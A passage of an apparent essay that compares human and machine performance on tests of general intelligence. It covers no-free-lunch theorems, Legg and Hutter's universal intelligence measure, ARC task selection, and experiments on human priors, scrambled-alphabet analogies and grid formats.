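where the sum runs over every possible function. Any list of results, good or bad, is therefore equally common under both algorithms. When the goal is to find the highest value, an algorithm that climbs towards higher values does no better across all functions than one that descends towards lower ones. Whatever an algorithm gains on some functions it loses on the rest.

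Wolpert had already proved similar theorems for learning from examples, which is closer to rule induction. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a version that only counts cases, in which every learning algorithm makes any given amount of error in equally many possible situations. Expecting all algorithms to do equally well requires the further assumption that all the situations are equally probable.

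Few people think real-world problems have a flat distribution, and Wolpert and Macready write that the problems a practitioner faces certainly will not. Under a flat distribution, nearly all data would be noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the chance that a program at least k bits shorter than a random string can produce it is at most 2^(1−k). For a saving of 20 bits, that is at most about one in half a million.

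Real data are very different from random data. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of several ordinary data sets, including a well-known collection of small photographs, far more than random labels would allow. They also found that networks designed for images could learn from tables of airline delays and advertising clicks rearranged as pictures. They conclude that data from unrelated fields have a lot of structure in common, so one learner biased toward simple patterns can do well in many of them.

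In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe exactly which sets of problems make all search algorithms perform equally well on average. If every function in the set is equally likely, the set must contain every rearrangement of each function's values. A set containing the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 must include 4, 1, 8, 2 and the other 22 orders. They consider it unlikely that problem classes of practical interest meet this condition. No test author would include every rearrangement of a sequence, because most would have no sensible continuation.

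Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems don't recommend a flat distribution. He adds that showing the real distribution isn't flat does not tell anyone which algorithm to prefer. For that, one must know how it differs from flat. With a probability P(f) for each problem, the chance that algorithm a produces the results y becomes

P(y | m, a) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, a) · P(f)

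This is a weighted average like the formula for S, with P(f) in place of the shares. Wolpert describes good performance as alignment between the algorithm and P(f). He objects to using description length to refute the theorems, because doing so just assumes a distribution that favours simple problems.

Goldblum and colleagues' experiments give some evidence for such a distribution, so the theorems are a poor argument against general ability as such. But excluding noise does not determine how to weight the remaining structured problems. Number series and grid puzzles both have plenty of structure, and changing the proportion of each can still change whether solver A or solver B has the higher average.

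Wolpert's analysis also applies to hidden test sets like those in the ARC competitions. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the system that does worst on the hidden tasks would work as well as choosing the one that does best. The usual practice of choosing the best therefore relies on an assumption that success on the hidden tasks will carry over to others. Wolpert remarks that this assumption is undisputed, although nobody has managed to state it mathematically.

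### A weighting by simplicity

A test that covers every problem needs unequal weights, and the best-known proposal gives simpler problems more weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) contrasts this approach with the flat distribution. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

Legg and Hutter built their definition of intelligence on this principle. In *Universal Intelligence*, they start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. An agent's universal intelligence is

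Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have equal weight. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a millionth as much as one that takes 10.

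Legg and Hutter compare IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with a very basic learner and conclude that the learner has the higher universal intelligence. The learner keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and how much reward followed, and usually picks the action with the best record. Deep Blue played brilliant chess but could do nothing else, and chess has a tiny weight in their measure because it is a fairly complicated environment. The learner would play terrible chess, but it could exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

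Legg and Hutter were less sure about people. A person should spot the pattern in a very simple environment, but much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory input. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, and said they would need experiments to find out.

The weighting has drawn criticism for heavily favoring simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on those of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

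Nobody can compute the measure exactly, either, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating it by generating random programs, treating each as an environment and testing the agent in it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

### How the reference machine changes the score

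The lengths K(μ) depend on the reference machine, the machine or language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter knew that changing it could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the choice was among simple machines.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such protection exists in general. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to maximize universal intelligence.

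Let a₁ be the first action AIXI takes. Imagine an environment in which an agent that starts with a₁ receives no reward for the rest of its existence, while an agent that starts with anything else always receives the maximum. Now choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε and leaves ε for all the others together. AIXI scores

(1 − ε) · 0 + ε · (its average elsewhere) ≤ ε

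and every agent with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. With ε at 0.01, AIXI gets at most 1% and its rivals get at least 99%, however foolish they are after the first move.

A related construction gives almost any agent a high score. It puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy (a rule for selecting actions) but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. Leike and Hutter show that, for any policy a computer can follow, some choice of reference machine brings the policy's score as close to the top score as one likes. Their example is the policy of doing nothing. They conclude that universal intelligence is subjective because it depends on the choice of machine.

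This conclusion is compatible with the standard result that changing the machine shifts description lengths by no more than a constant. That result protects a sequence predictor, which sees the correct answer after every guess, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. But an agent that chooses actions can avoid a safe option forever because it expects a disaster, and so never learn that the option was safe.

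Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, and nobody would design a serious test around them. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal requires the machine to be easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter also describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to identify the natural machines mathematically, which failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

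Rule-induction puzzles don't contain such traps, since a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the others. But a biased language can still reverse a ranking. If solver A gets a puzzle right and solver B gets it wrong, a language that describes that puzzle in very few symbols and every other puzzle at length will put A ahead. Legg and Hutter could be right that sensible languages seldom disagree so strongly, but they expect this of particular machines and no general theorem supports it.

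### People and Q-learning on the same test

Researchers in Spain and Australia tested the idea on people. In their experiment, 20 people and a simple learning program went through the same small artificial worlds (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011, *Comparing humans and AI agents*).

Each world had three to nine cells, joined at random by one-way links. The player and two characters named Good and Evil moved from cell to cell. Good and Evil both followed the same hidden, repeating sequence of moves. The player received a positive reward for landing on the same cell as Good and a negative one for landing on Evil's. This was a rule-induction task with rewards, because the player had to work out which character was which and predict where Good would go next.

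Everyone played seven worlds, with 20 moves in the smallest and 80 in the largest. The hidden sequence had on average as many moves as the world had cells, so it repeated about seven to nine times. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and moving at random would earn 0 on average.

The participants were doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department. They saw coloured squares and abstract symbols, chosen so that nothing on the screen would suggest which character was Evil. They were compared with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and updates those estimates as it plays. Q-learning resembles the table-keeping learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above Deep Blue.

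| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference in average reward was not statistically significant (p = 0.506), and it did not depend reliably on the size of the world. Both did worse as the hidden sequence became more complex. The researchers measured complexity by how far a standard compression program could shorten the sequence.

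With only 20 participants, this result does not establish that people and Q-learning were equal. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) ran several programs for 10,000 moves in a similar world with eight cells. Q-learning eventually averaged about 0.63. A trivial program that stepped onto Good's cell when adjacent to it, and otherwise moved at random, came close to 0.5, though it was given Good's identity from the start. Both the people and Q-learning were therefore still far from the best possible play when their short sessions ended.

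The researchers wrote that they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they inferred that the test had failed to measure the real difference between the algorithm and the participants from a university department. Some details had favoured the program. The researchers had chosen its two settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, with 10,000 moves per session, for a total of four billion moves of preparation, while the human participants had only a page of instructions.

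They mostly blamed the distribution of worlds. Weighting worlds by simplicity makes those with very simple patterns highly probable and, in their view, leaves no room for rich interaction even in the complex ones. They wanted future tests to give more weight to worlds where a player can build on earlier knowledge, deal with others and meet characters that respond.

In 2012, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues added further explanations of the experiment in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. What people learned in one world was of no use in the next, so they could not benefit from reusing knowledge, which people should be good at. The small number of characters also kept the table manageable, with only 18 ways to place the player, Good and Evil in the smallest world.

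The 2012 paper also criticises the weighting. If a designer drew environments at random according to Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment that needed only one bit of description would come up half the time. A long description doesn't necessarily make an environment hard, because the agent may never meet the complicated parts. The researchers also doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well on all of them.

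These are good reasons to distrust the result, but the experiment is weak evidence against Legg and Hutter's measure in particular. The researchers fixed the number of cells in each world and used a generator that could not produce every possible environment. A test closer to the definition might have given people a larger lead or no lead.

The researchers' reasoning was also somewhat circular. They were already confident that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, and when the test didn't show this, they decided it contained the wrong tasks. Most people would do the same, and psychologists also check new tests against cases where they think they know the answer. But a designer who adjusts the tasks until people win can't then present that result as a discovery.

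### Building the test around human knowledge

Chollet drew the opposite lesson from the no free lunch theorems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he takes their central message to be that a learner must make assumptions about its data, and he attributes the power of human learning to the particular assumptions people are born with. He therefore proposed basing a test of "human-like general intelligence" on innate human knowledge rather than aiming for neutrality. The test's designers should state which knowledge it assumes and revise it as psychologists learn more.

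The two approaches led to opposite decisions about whether to use flat grids. The Good and Evil worlds use cells with arbitrary connections. Their designers rejected a flat grid because people and many animals have a built-in sense of direction and distance that would give them an unfair advantage. ARC consists almost entirely of flat grids. Chollet considers a sense of space part of the core knowledge that every test-taker may be assumed to have, and thinks a machine without it should acquire it before the test.

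Stating the assumptions makes the claim narrower and easier to check. A high score on ARC is evidence of ability on problems that suit human minds, and Chollet does not present it as a measure of intelligence in every conceivable world. This approach also avoids the problem of choosing a reference machine, because human psychology takes its place. However, the score does not reflect a machine's unusual talents, such as finding patterns in thousands of numbers at once.

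However, psychology only partly settles the question. Chollet admits that the boundary between innate knowledge and innate ways of learning is partly subjective, and says that navigating a flat space, for example, could count as either. He also notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that ARC covers only part of core knowledge.

The list of permitted notions also doesn't set how often each should appear. A set with a thousand puzzles about symmetry and ten about counting would satisfy the rule, and so would a set with those numbers reversed. Two solvers with different strengths could rank in one order on the first set and the opposite order on the second, as in the example of series and grids. In ARC, these shares come from the habits of the people who wrote the tasks and the filters they applied afterwards.

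### Tasks chosen because machines fail them

One of those filters is based on what machines can do. Chollet and colleagues list "easy for humans, hard for AI" among the design guidelines for ARC-AGI-2. They also aimed to avoid puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of candidate rules, because they considered success on such puzzles uninformative about progress towards AGI. According to Vahdati and colleagues, each new version of ARC addresses limitations revealed by progress on the previous one.

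A test built in this way favours people. Suppose that people can solve 60 of 100 candidate puzzles and a machine can also solve 60, so that they score equally on the full set. If their strengths are unrelated, both can solve 36 of the same puzzles. A designer who keeps only the puzzles people can solve has 60 left, on which people score 100% and the machine 60%. If the designer then removes the puzzles that the machine can solve, 24 remain, on which people score 100% and the machine 0%.

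A test designer could just as well choose tasks that favor machines. On a test made up of puzzles with very long lists, for example, machines could score 100% and people almost nothing.

ARC's selection was milder than in this example. The guideline influenced which puzzles the authors wrote, but the published goals do not describe a rule for deleting every puzzle that a particular model solved. How much this selection changed the gap is therefore unknown, although the direction is clear.

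The defence of selecting tasks this way is that ARC is meant to find gaps between people and machines. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the purpose of ARC-AGI-3 as pointing towards AGI and "identifying what remains necessary to achieve it". Selecting tasks that people can do and machines can't does not undermine that purpose. If ordinary people can learn a game in ten minutes and the best machines can't, the machines lack something that people have, however long the designers searched for that game. One such game is enough to refute the claim that a machine can learn whatever a person can.

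The defence doesn't cover the size of the gap. In the example, the 100-point difference between people and the machine on the last 24 puzzles is almost no evidence of how they compare in general. Vahdati and colleagues nevertheless draw a conclusion from the size of a gap. The gap between people and the best AI system was larger on a preview of ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-1, and they take this to reveal that AI systems lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence. The gap on the preview did show that those systems failed at something people could do, but comparing its size with that of the earlier gap adds little, because the tasks were chosen in a different way.

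ARC's makers have also used the benchmark to rank systems, as well as to find gaps. Chollet and colleagues wanted ARC-AGI-2 to "better differentiate between systems" with different levels of reasoning ability. *ARC-AGI-3* goes further and scores every machine on a scale set by human move counts. People will read any benchmark leaderboard with a human entry as a ranking of machines and humans, whatever its makers intended.

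Rankings of machines are open to the same objection. Removing puzzles that brute force can solve lowers the scores of brute-force programs relative to other programs. ARC's makers intended this, and they may be right that exhaustive search is a dead end. But because they removed those puzzles, the low scores of brute-force programs on ARC-AGI-2 are not independent evidence for that view.

Choosing tasks that machines find hard makes it harder for them to pass a human baseline, so this bias can't explain why the leading models of late 2026 score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than any average from the human study. If anything, it makes that result more impressive. The effect probably weakened with time, though, because the designers knew only the weaknesses of the systems that existed when they wrote the tasks. Those tasks need not be especially hard for a later model with different weaknesses.

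The filter for human solvability still favours people. Some of the candidate puzzles it removed from ARC-AGI-2 were probably faulty or ambiguous, but others may have been sound but too hard for the people who tried them. ARC Prize could run current models on the sound ones. If the models solved many of them, the published scores would understate the models' lead over people on puzzles of this kind. If the models failed as often as people did, that would suggest that both find the same puzzles hard.

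## Human priors: experiments that change the tasks and compare people with machines again

Changing the mix of tasks in a test can change whether people or machines score higher. Some researchers have changed the tasks themselves. They make two versions of a task, one of which fits human priors better, and test people and machines on both. If people lead because they are better learners, they should keep most of that lead on the version that fits their priors less well, whereas a lead that comes from their priors should shrink or reverse.

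### Boards with and without a rule

Kumar and colleagues compared people and machines on a tile game in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*. The player sees a 7-by-7 board of white tiles with one red tile showing. Clicking a white tile reveals whether it is red or blue, and the player has to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On the structured boards, a small grammar arranges the red tiles in a chain, a tree or a loop.

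The control boards had to resemble the structured boards without following the grammar. The researchers trained a neural network on structured boards to predict the colour of a covered tile from the other 48, and it was about 99% accurate. They then started with randomly coloured boards and recoloured one tile at a time using the network's probabilities, going over each board 20 times. The resulting boards matched the structured ones in the balance of red and blue and in how often adjacent tiles had the same colour.

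Fifty people played 24 boards each. Half of the people saw only structured boards, and the other half saw only control boards. The machine players were small networks that had already played a million games on boards of the same type.

People did better on the structured boards than on the controls, while the networks did better on the controls. The first network lost to people on both. The researchers then added a convolutional layer, which processes neighbouring cells together and so builds in the assumption that nearby tiles are related. This version beat people on the control boards but lost to them on the structured ones.

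So neither people nor the network played better on every kind of board. People also seemed to use the rules. In one example, once they recognised a chain, they clicked only along its line, while the network kept trying tiles elsewhere. People also did better on the few control boards that fit the grammar by chance than on the other controls.

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with 800 people, eight kinds of rule and four kinds of network. People again did better on rule-based boards than on controls, while all four kinds of network did better on the controls on average. Compared directly with the main network, people did better on the rule-based boards for seven of the eight rules, and the network did better on the controls for seven of the eight. But the network's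 average lead over all eight sets of controls was not statistically significant (p = 0.341).

Some rules did not fit this pattern. People found symmetrical boards no easier than their controls, and the main network did better on rectangles and crosses than on their controls. The pyramid and symmetry boards also differed from their controls in some of the statistics the researchers had tried to match.

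A more serious problem is that a neural network produced the control boards. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these boards may contain regularities that other networks pick up easily and people don't. This could explain why some networks trained only on rule-based boards did better on the controls, which they had never seen, than on new rule-based boards. The researchers took that result as a sign that the networks had learned statistics instead of rules, but it fits either explanation. Controls made without a neural network, for instance by searching random boards for ones with the right statistics, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

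People also had far less practice than the main network in the larger study, which trained for two million games while they got a short explanation and 24 boards. The experiments therefore compare the expectations people already have with those a network acquires in training. They do not show how well people would do on the control boards after long practice.

### Training a network on human descriptions

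Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, tried to give networks some of the expectations that people have. To measure those expectations, they first showed a person a 4 by 4 board of red and white tiles with one tile covered, and asked which colour would make the board fit "a very simple rule". The next person received the completed board with a different tile covered. After many such steps, the boards that came up most often were those that people find most natural. The researchers kept the 500 most frequent of the 65,536 (2^16) possible boards.

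They again used a neural network to make control boards with similar statistics. People playing the tile game did better on the human-made boards than on the controls. A network trained only on human-made boards still did better on the controls, so training on boards that people find natural was not enough to reproduce the human pattern.

The researchers then gave the network a second job during training. While playing, it also had to predict a numerical summary of a description of the hidden board. They compared four kinds of description:

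| Description of the board | Easier boards for the trained network |
|---|---|
| Written by people, using ideas such as lines, shapes and letters | Human-made |
| List of the row and column of every red tile | Controls |
| Drawing program with reusable parts | Human-made |
| Drawing program without reusable parts | No reliable difference |

Training on people's descriptions improved the network's play on human-made boards and made it worse on the controls. General improvement would have raised both scores, so the network had become more like people in what it found easy. Training on lists of rows and columns, which specified each board exactly, did not have this effect. The effect apparently came from the concepts people used to shorten their descriptions. The programs came from DreamCoder, the system that Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted for ARC. DreamCoder can save a frequently used sequence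 of instructions, such as one that draws a U shape, and treat it as a single instruction. When it could save sequences this way, boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs.

The study was small. It used tiny boards and small networks, with 15 trained copies for each kind of description, and compared them with 50 people. It still gives good evidence that a network can acquire a preference for human-made boards from human language, and so that this preference does not require a human brain.

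### One video game, redrawn

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed how a game looked but kept its rules the same. The player moves a figure across platforms and up ladders, collects a key and takes it to a door, avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal. Those who finished earned $1.

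| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading objects, such as enemies drawn as coins or ice cream | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder a different colour | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
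| Coloured blocks everywhere, hiding which ones matter | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Objects, meanings, surfaces and similarities all hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

People took about eleven times as long to finish when all the visual clues were hidden, and their movements looked almost random. The true slowdown was probably larger, because many people quit this version even after the researchers raised the pay to $2.25. Some who finished said they had managed it only by memorising the game.

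Turning the game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways raised the average time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. Both changes affected people less than hiding the objects did. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before trying the door, but only 42 of 120 people did so when both were plain blocks. Much of people's speed in the original therefore came from recognising keys and doors and knowing what they are for.

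No learning program of the time could finish the full game, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. People finished this game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 after the researchers replaced its familiar pictures. The program needed about four million actions for either version. In further tests, hiding meanings, objects or usable surfaces made no reliable difference to the program. Giving similar things different appearances nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its convolutional network is also biased toward treating things that look alike the same way. These averages come from five successful runs, so they do not show whether a change made the program fail more often.

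Removing the familiar pictures hurt people's performance much more than the program's, but people still needed only about one six-hundredth as many actions. Even if the elevenfold slowdown from the larger game applied here, they would need roughly a hundredth as many. This remaining lead doesn't measure pure learning ability either, because the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually means left and that games have a goal.

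Human priors can also lower people's scores. The researchers made a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. The 30 human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A test made up of such games would rank the random program above people, even though nobody would call it more intelligent.

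Commercial games tend to have the opposite bias. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) uses ten popular games from the 1990s, chosen partly because game designers rely on expectations that people already have. ARC-AGI-3 also relies on core knowledge, though its games contain no princesses or keys to recognise. Redrawing its public games so that objects no longer stood out from the background would show how much the human move counts depend on that knowledge.

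### Scrambled alphabets

Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, including many puzzles. Researchers have therefore changed the alphabet in letter-string analogies to test whether the models can reason about an unfamiliar problem. In a typical item with the ordinary alphabet, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m.

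Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022, journal version 2023) that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy. The people tested on letter-string analogies were 57 undergraduates, whose scores varied widely. The study also used digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with one entry missing. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the digit-matrix result with a different model, Mixtral-8x7B.

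In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West questioned the original claim. They told GPT-3 and human participants to use a fictional alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, so the letter after f is z. Answers could also require moving two places instead of one. GPT-3 did much worse on these problems.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test in which 263 people solved 14 problems each. Some problems used the ordinary alphabet, some an alphabet with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and some a made-up sequence of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models' scores fell sharply.

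The difference was smaller on harder problems. When the solver also had to adapt the rule, for example by applying it to a string in reverse order, people scored 35.8% and GPT-4 27.1%. On these problems, people also did much worse with symbols than with letters. With three such adaptations, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%, and neither score depended much on the alphabet. Changing the alphabet therefore separated people from models most clearly on easy problems.

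In the digit matrices, Lewis and Mitchell either moved the missing entry from its usual place in the bottom right corner or replaced the digits with symbols.

| | Original | Missing entry moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 outscored people by 9.5 percentage points on the original puzzles, where the gap was in the bottom right corner, and trailed them by more than 29 when the gap was somewhere else. It could locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple puzzle, so it had not simply misread the layout. One possible reason is that language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, which is what filling the bottom right corner requires. A gap in the middle removes that advantage.

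Lewis and Mitchell argue that a solver with robust abstract reasoning should do about equally well on the original and the altered problems. Dubey and colleagues' players would also fail by that standard, since they were much slower in an altered game with the same rules and solution. A drop in performance on an altered task is good evidence that the solver was relying on something familiar, but weaker evidence that it cannot reason.

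### A dispute about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled alphabet also tests counting. To see that v has moved two places to m in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find both letters in the list and compare their positions. When asked how far apart two letters were, GPT-4 answered correctly only 10.8% of the time.

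The researchers therefore let GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it to use code for counting. It typically looked up the position of each letter, worked out the rule from the numbers and applied it. Its accuracy was not reliably different from people's (p = 0.92). When told not to run code, the same system scored 22.5%, about the same as ordinary GPT-4 (21.7%).

This shows that GPT-4 could often find the rule once it had reliable positions, but not that counting caused every failure Lewis and Mitchell observed. In their checks, the GPT models could usually name the letter just before or after another in an altered alphabet, which is all the counting that many of the simpler problems require. Finding the distance between two letters is a different operation, so both results can be correct.

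Whether the comparison with people is fair depends on what the test is meant to measure. People could not run code, but they could look at the alphabet and count along it. Webb and colleagues argue that a test of analogy should remove obstacles unrelated to analogy, as psychologists try to do with young children. That is a reasonable aim, but turning letters into position numbers also turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. They accept this but reply that people solve problems this way too, and that the model arrived at the conversion on its own.

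Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) report in a preprint of their reply that they recruited 99 people for problems with steps of one letter and 97 others for problems with steps of two. Each person solved six problems, while GPT-4 with code attempted only 60 of each kind because the researchers had to mark its answers by hand. GPT-4 with code did about as well with a second scrambled alphabet that the researchers had made up, so it had probably not memorised the published problems.

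Some of the wrong answers followed another sensible rule. In one problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the fictional alphabet, which gives j r q a h. Swapping the second and fourth letters explains the example equally well and gives h a q r j. In the published version, 38% of the errors GPT-4 made with code followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found for people. As with the sequence 1, 2, 4, part of the score depends on whether the solver picks the intended rule over other valid ones.

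### The same alphabet in 2026

Much of this dispute no longer applies to current models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 scrambled-alphabet problems each.

| | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
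| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The best models can now solve problems that use an unfamiliar alphabet. Four of the five models scored above the human average of 51.5% on problems with two-letter steps, an average Long and colleagues took from Webb's experiment. Even at its lowest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4, which is older than the GPT-6 models that lead on ARC, scored 89.3% on problems with one-letter steps.

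The test used only one scrambled alphabet, and the problems had been public for about three years, so some models may have seen them in training. Testing the models on a new alphabet, like the one Webb and colleagues made for GPT-4, would be a simple check.

The lower scores are also hard to interpret. One type of problem requires replacing a letter that is out of sequence. When the sequence moved two letters at a time, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of these problems and GLM-5.3 solved 7%. GPT-4 with code had missed all ten of its problems of this type, each time giving an answer that followed another rule that fitted the example. Some of the 2026 models may have failed for the same reason, though Long and colleagues did not classify the errors. GPT-5.4 nearly always gave the intended answer. It may tend toward the same rules as the problems' author, or it may have learned that tendency from published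 puzzles.

### Colours for people, numbers for models

As in ARC-AGI-3, people see ARC's grid puzzles as coloured shapes, while models usually receive rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, to measure the effect on models. Each solver had one attempt per puzzle. The table shows the results at the medium reasoning setting, without tools.

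| | Digits | Images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| People | – | 73.0% |

On the same puzzles, o3 scored four points higher than people with digits but 67 points lower with images. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in an image, and letting o3 analyse the image with Python code raised its score to 29.2%. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also found that simply turning ARC grids into pictures made models do worse, although people find pictures much easier. These models are from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

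Digits are probably the fairer format for a model if the aim is to test reasoning and not visual perception. But digits also have an order that colours lack, so a model can use a rule such as "remove the shapes with the lowest colour numbers". Beger and colleagues found Gemini 2.5 Pro using colour numbers to break ties between shapes of the same size. Such a rule can fit the examples by accident, and a person looking at colours wouldn't think of it. Renumbering the colours at random would show how often this matters, because it changes the digits but not the puzzle.

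Developers also choose the format that suits their model. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine ways of writing a grid as text and chose rows of comma-separated numbers. All nine would be poor ways to show the puzzle to a person, but Beger and colleagues showed people only the images, so their study doesn't measure how much worse people would do with the digits.

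Even when people and models get the same input, it can suit one side better. In *V-MAGE* (2025), five novices and several models played video games from the same screenshots, with the same written rules and the game paused between moves. The novices scored close to the maximum on the easier levels, while the models fell far behind as the games demanded more planning and a better sense of timing. Part of that gap was visual, because screenshots suit people better than models.

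### The solver and the fit

In these experiments, how well a task suited each solver could determine whether people or machines did better. The ranking of people and a convolutional network reversed on boards with similar tile statistics, and the ranking of people and GPT-4 reversed when a gap moved to another cell. A lead for either people or machines on one version of a task is therefore weak evidence of a general advantage.

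It is harder to say how much of the human lead would remain without priors. No experiment can remove them all, since every solver needs some. A more practical approach is to make many versions of a task, only some of which suit people, and measure how quickly each solver's score falls. Dubey and colleagues came closest to this with people, but their learning program played only a smaller game.

Unlike today's large models, the machines in the tile and video games were small networks, and most had learned only from the game itself. If a few thousand descriptions of red tiles can shift a small network towards human preferences, training on human writing has probably shifted large models much further. Tasks chosen to suit people may therefore suit these models too, which would help explain why they do so well on ARC. Researchers could test this by giving a current model the rule-based boards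 and their controls. If the model did better on the rule-based boards, as people do, it would probably share some of the priors that once gave people an advantage over machines.

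## Novelty: what practice and training do to the comparison

A solver's priors come partly from its history, which includes evolution, childhood and school for a person, and training data for a machine. That history also determines how new a task is to the solver. An unpublished puzzle is new to a human volunteer but may be largely familiar to a model that has practised on a million similar ones.

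### Degrees of novelty

A test can contain items the solver has already seen, new items from a familiar task-generating distribution, or items from a new distribution. For example, a student who has already seen an exam's questions can answer from memory. If the questions are new but resemble those in past papers, the student can use practised methods. If the exam is in a subject the student never took, neither memory nor practice will help much.

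Keeping the items secret prevents only the memorising of answers. Suppose a randomly generated practice puzzle has a probability q of being so similar to a given test puzzle that the same method solves both. After N practice puzzles, the chance of at least one such match is

1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−qN)

If q is one in a million, a thousand practice puzzles give a chance of about 0.1%, and three million give 95%. The solver has never seen the test puzzle in either case.

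### Matrix puzzles and a giveaway in the answers

Computer-generated matrix puzzles illustrate this well because their makers know exactly which distribution the items come from. They imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven published in 1938. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing and chooses it from a set of options.

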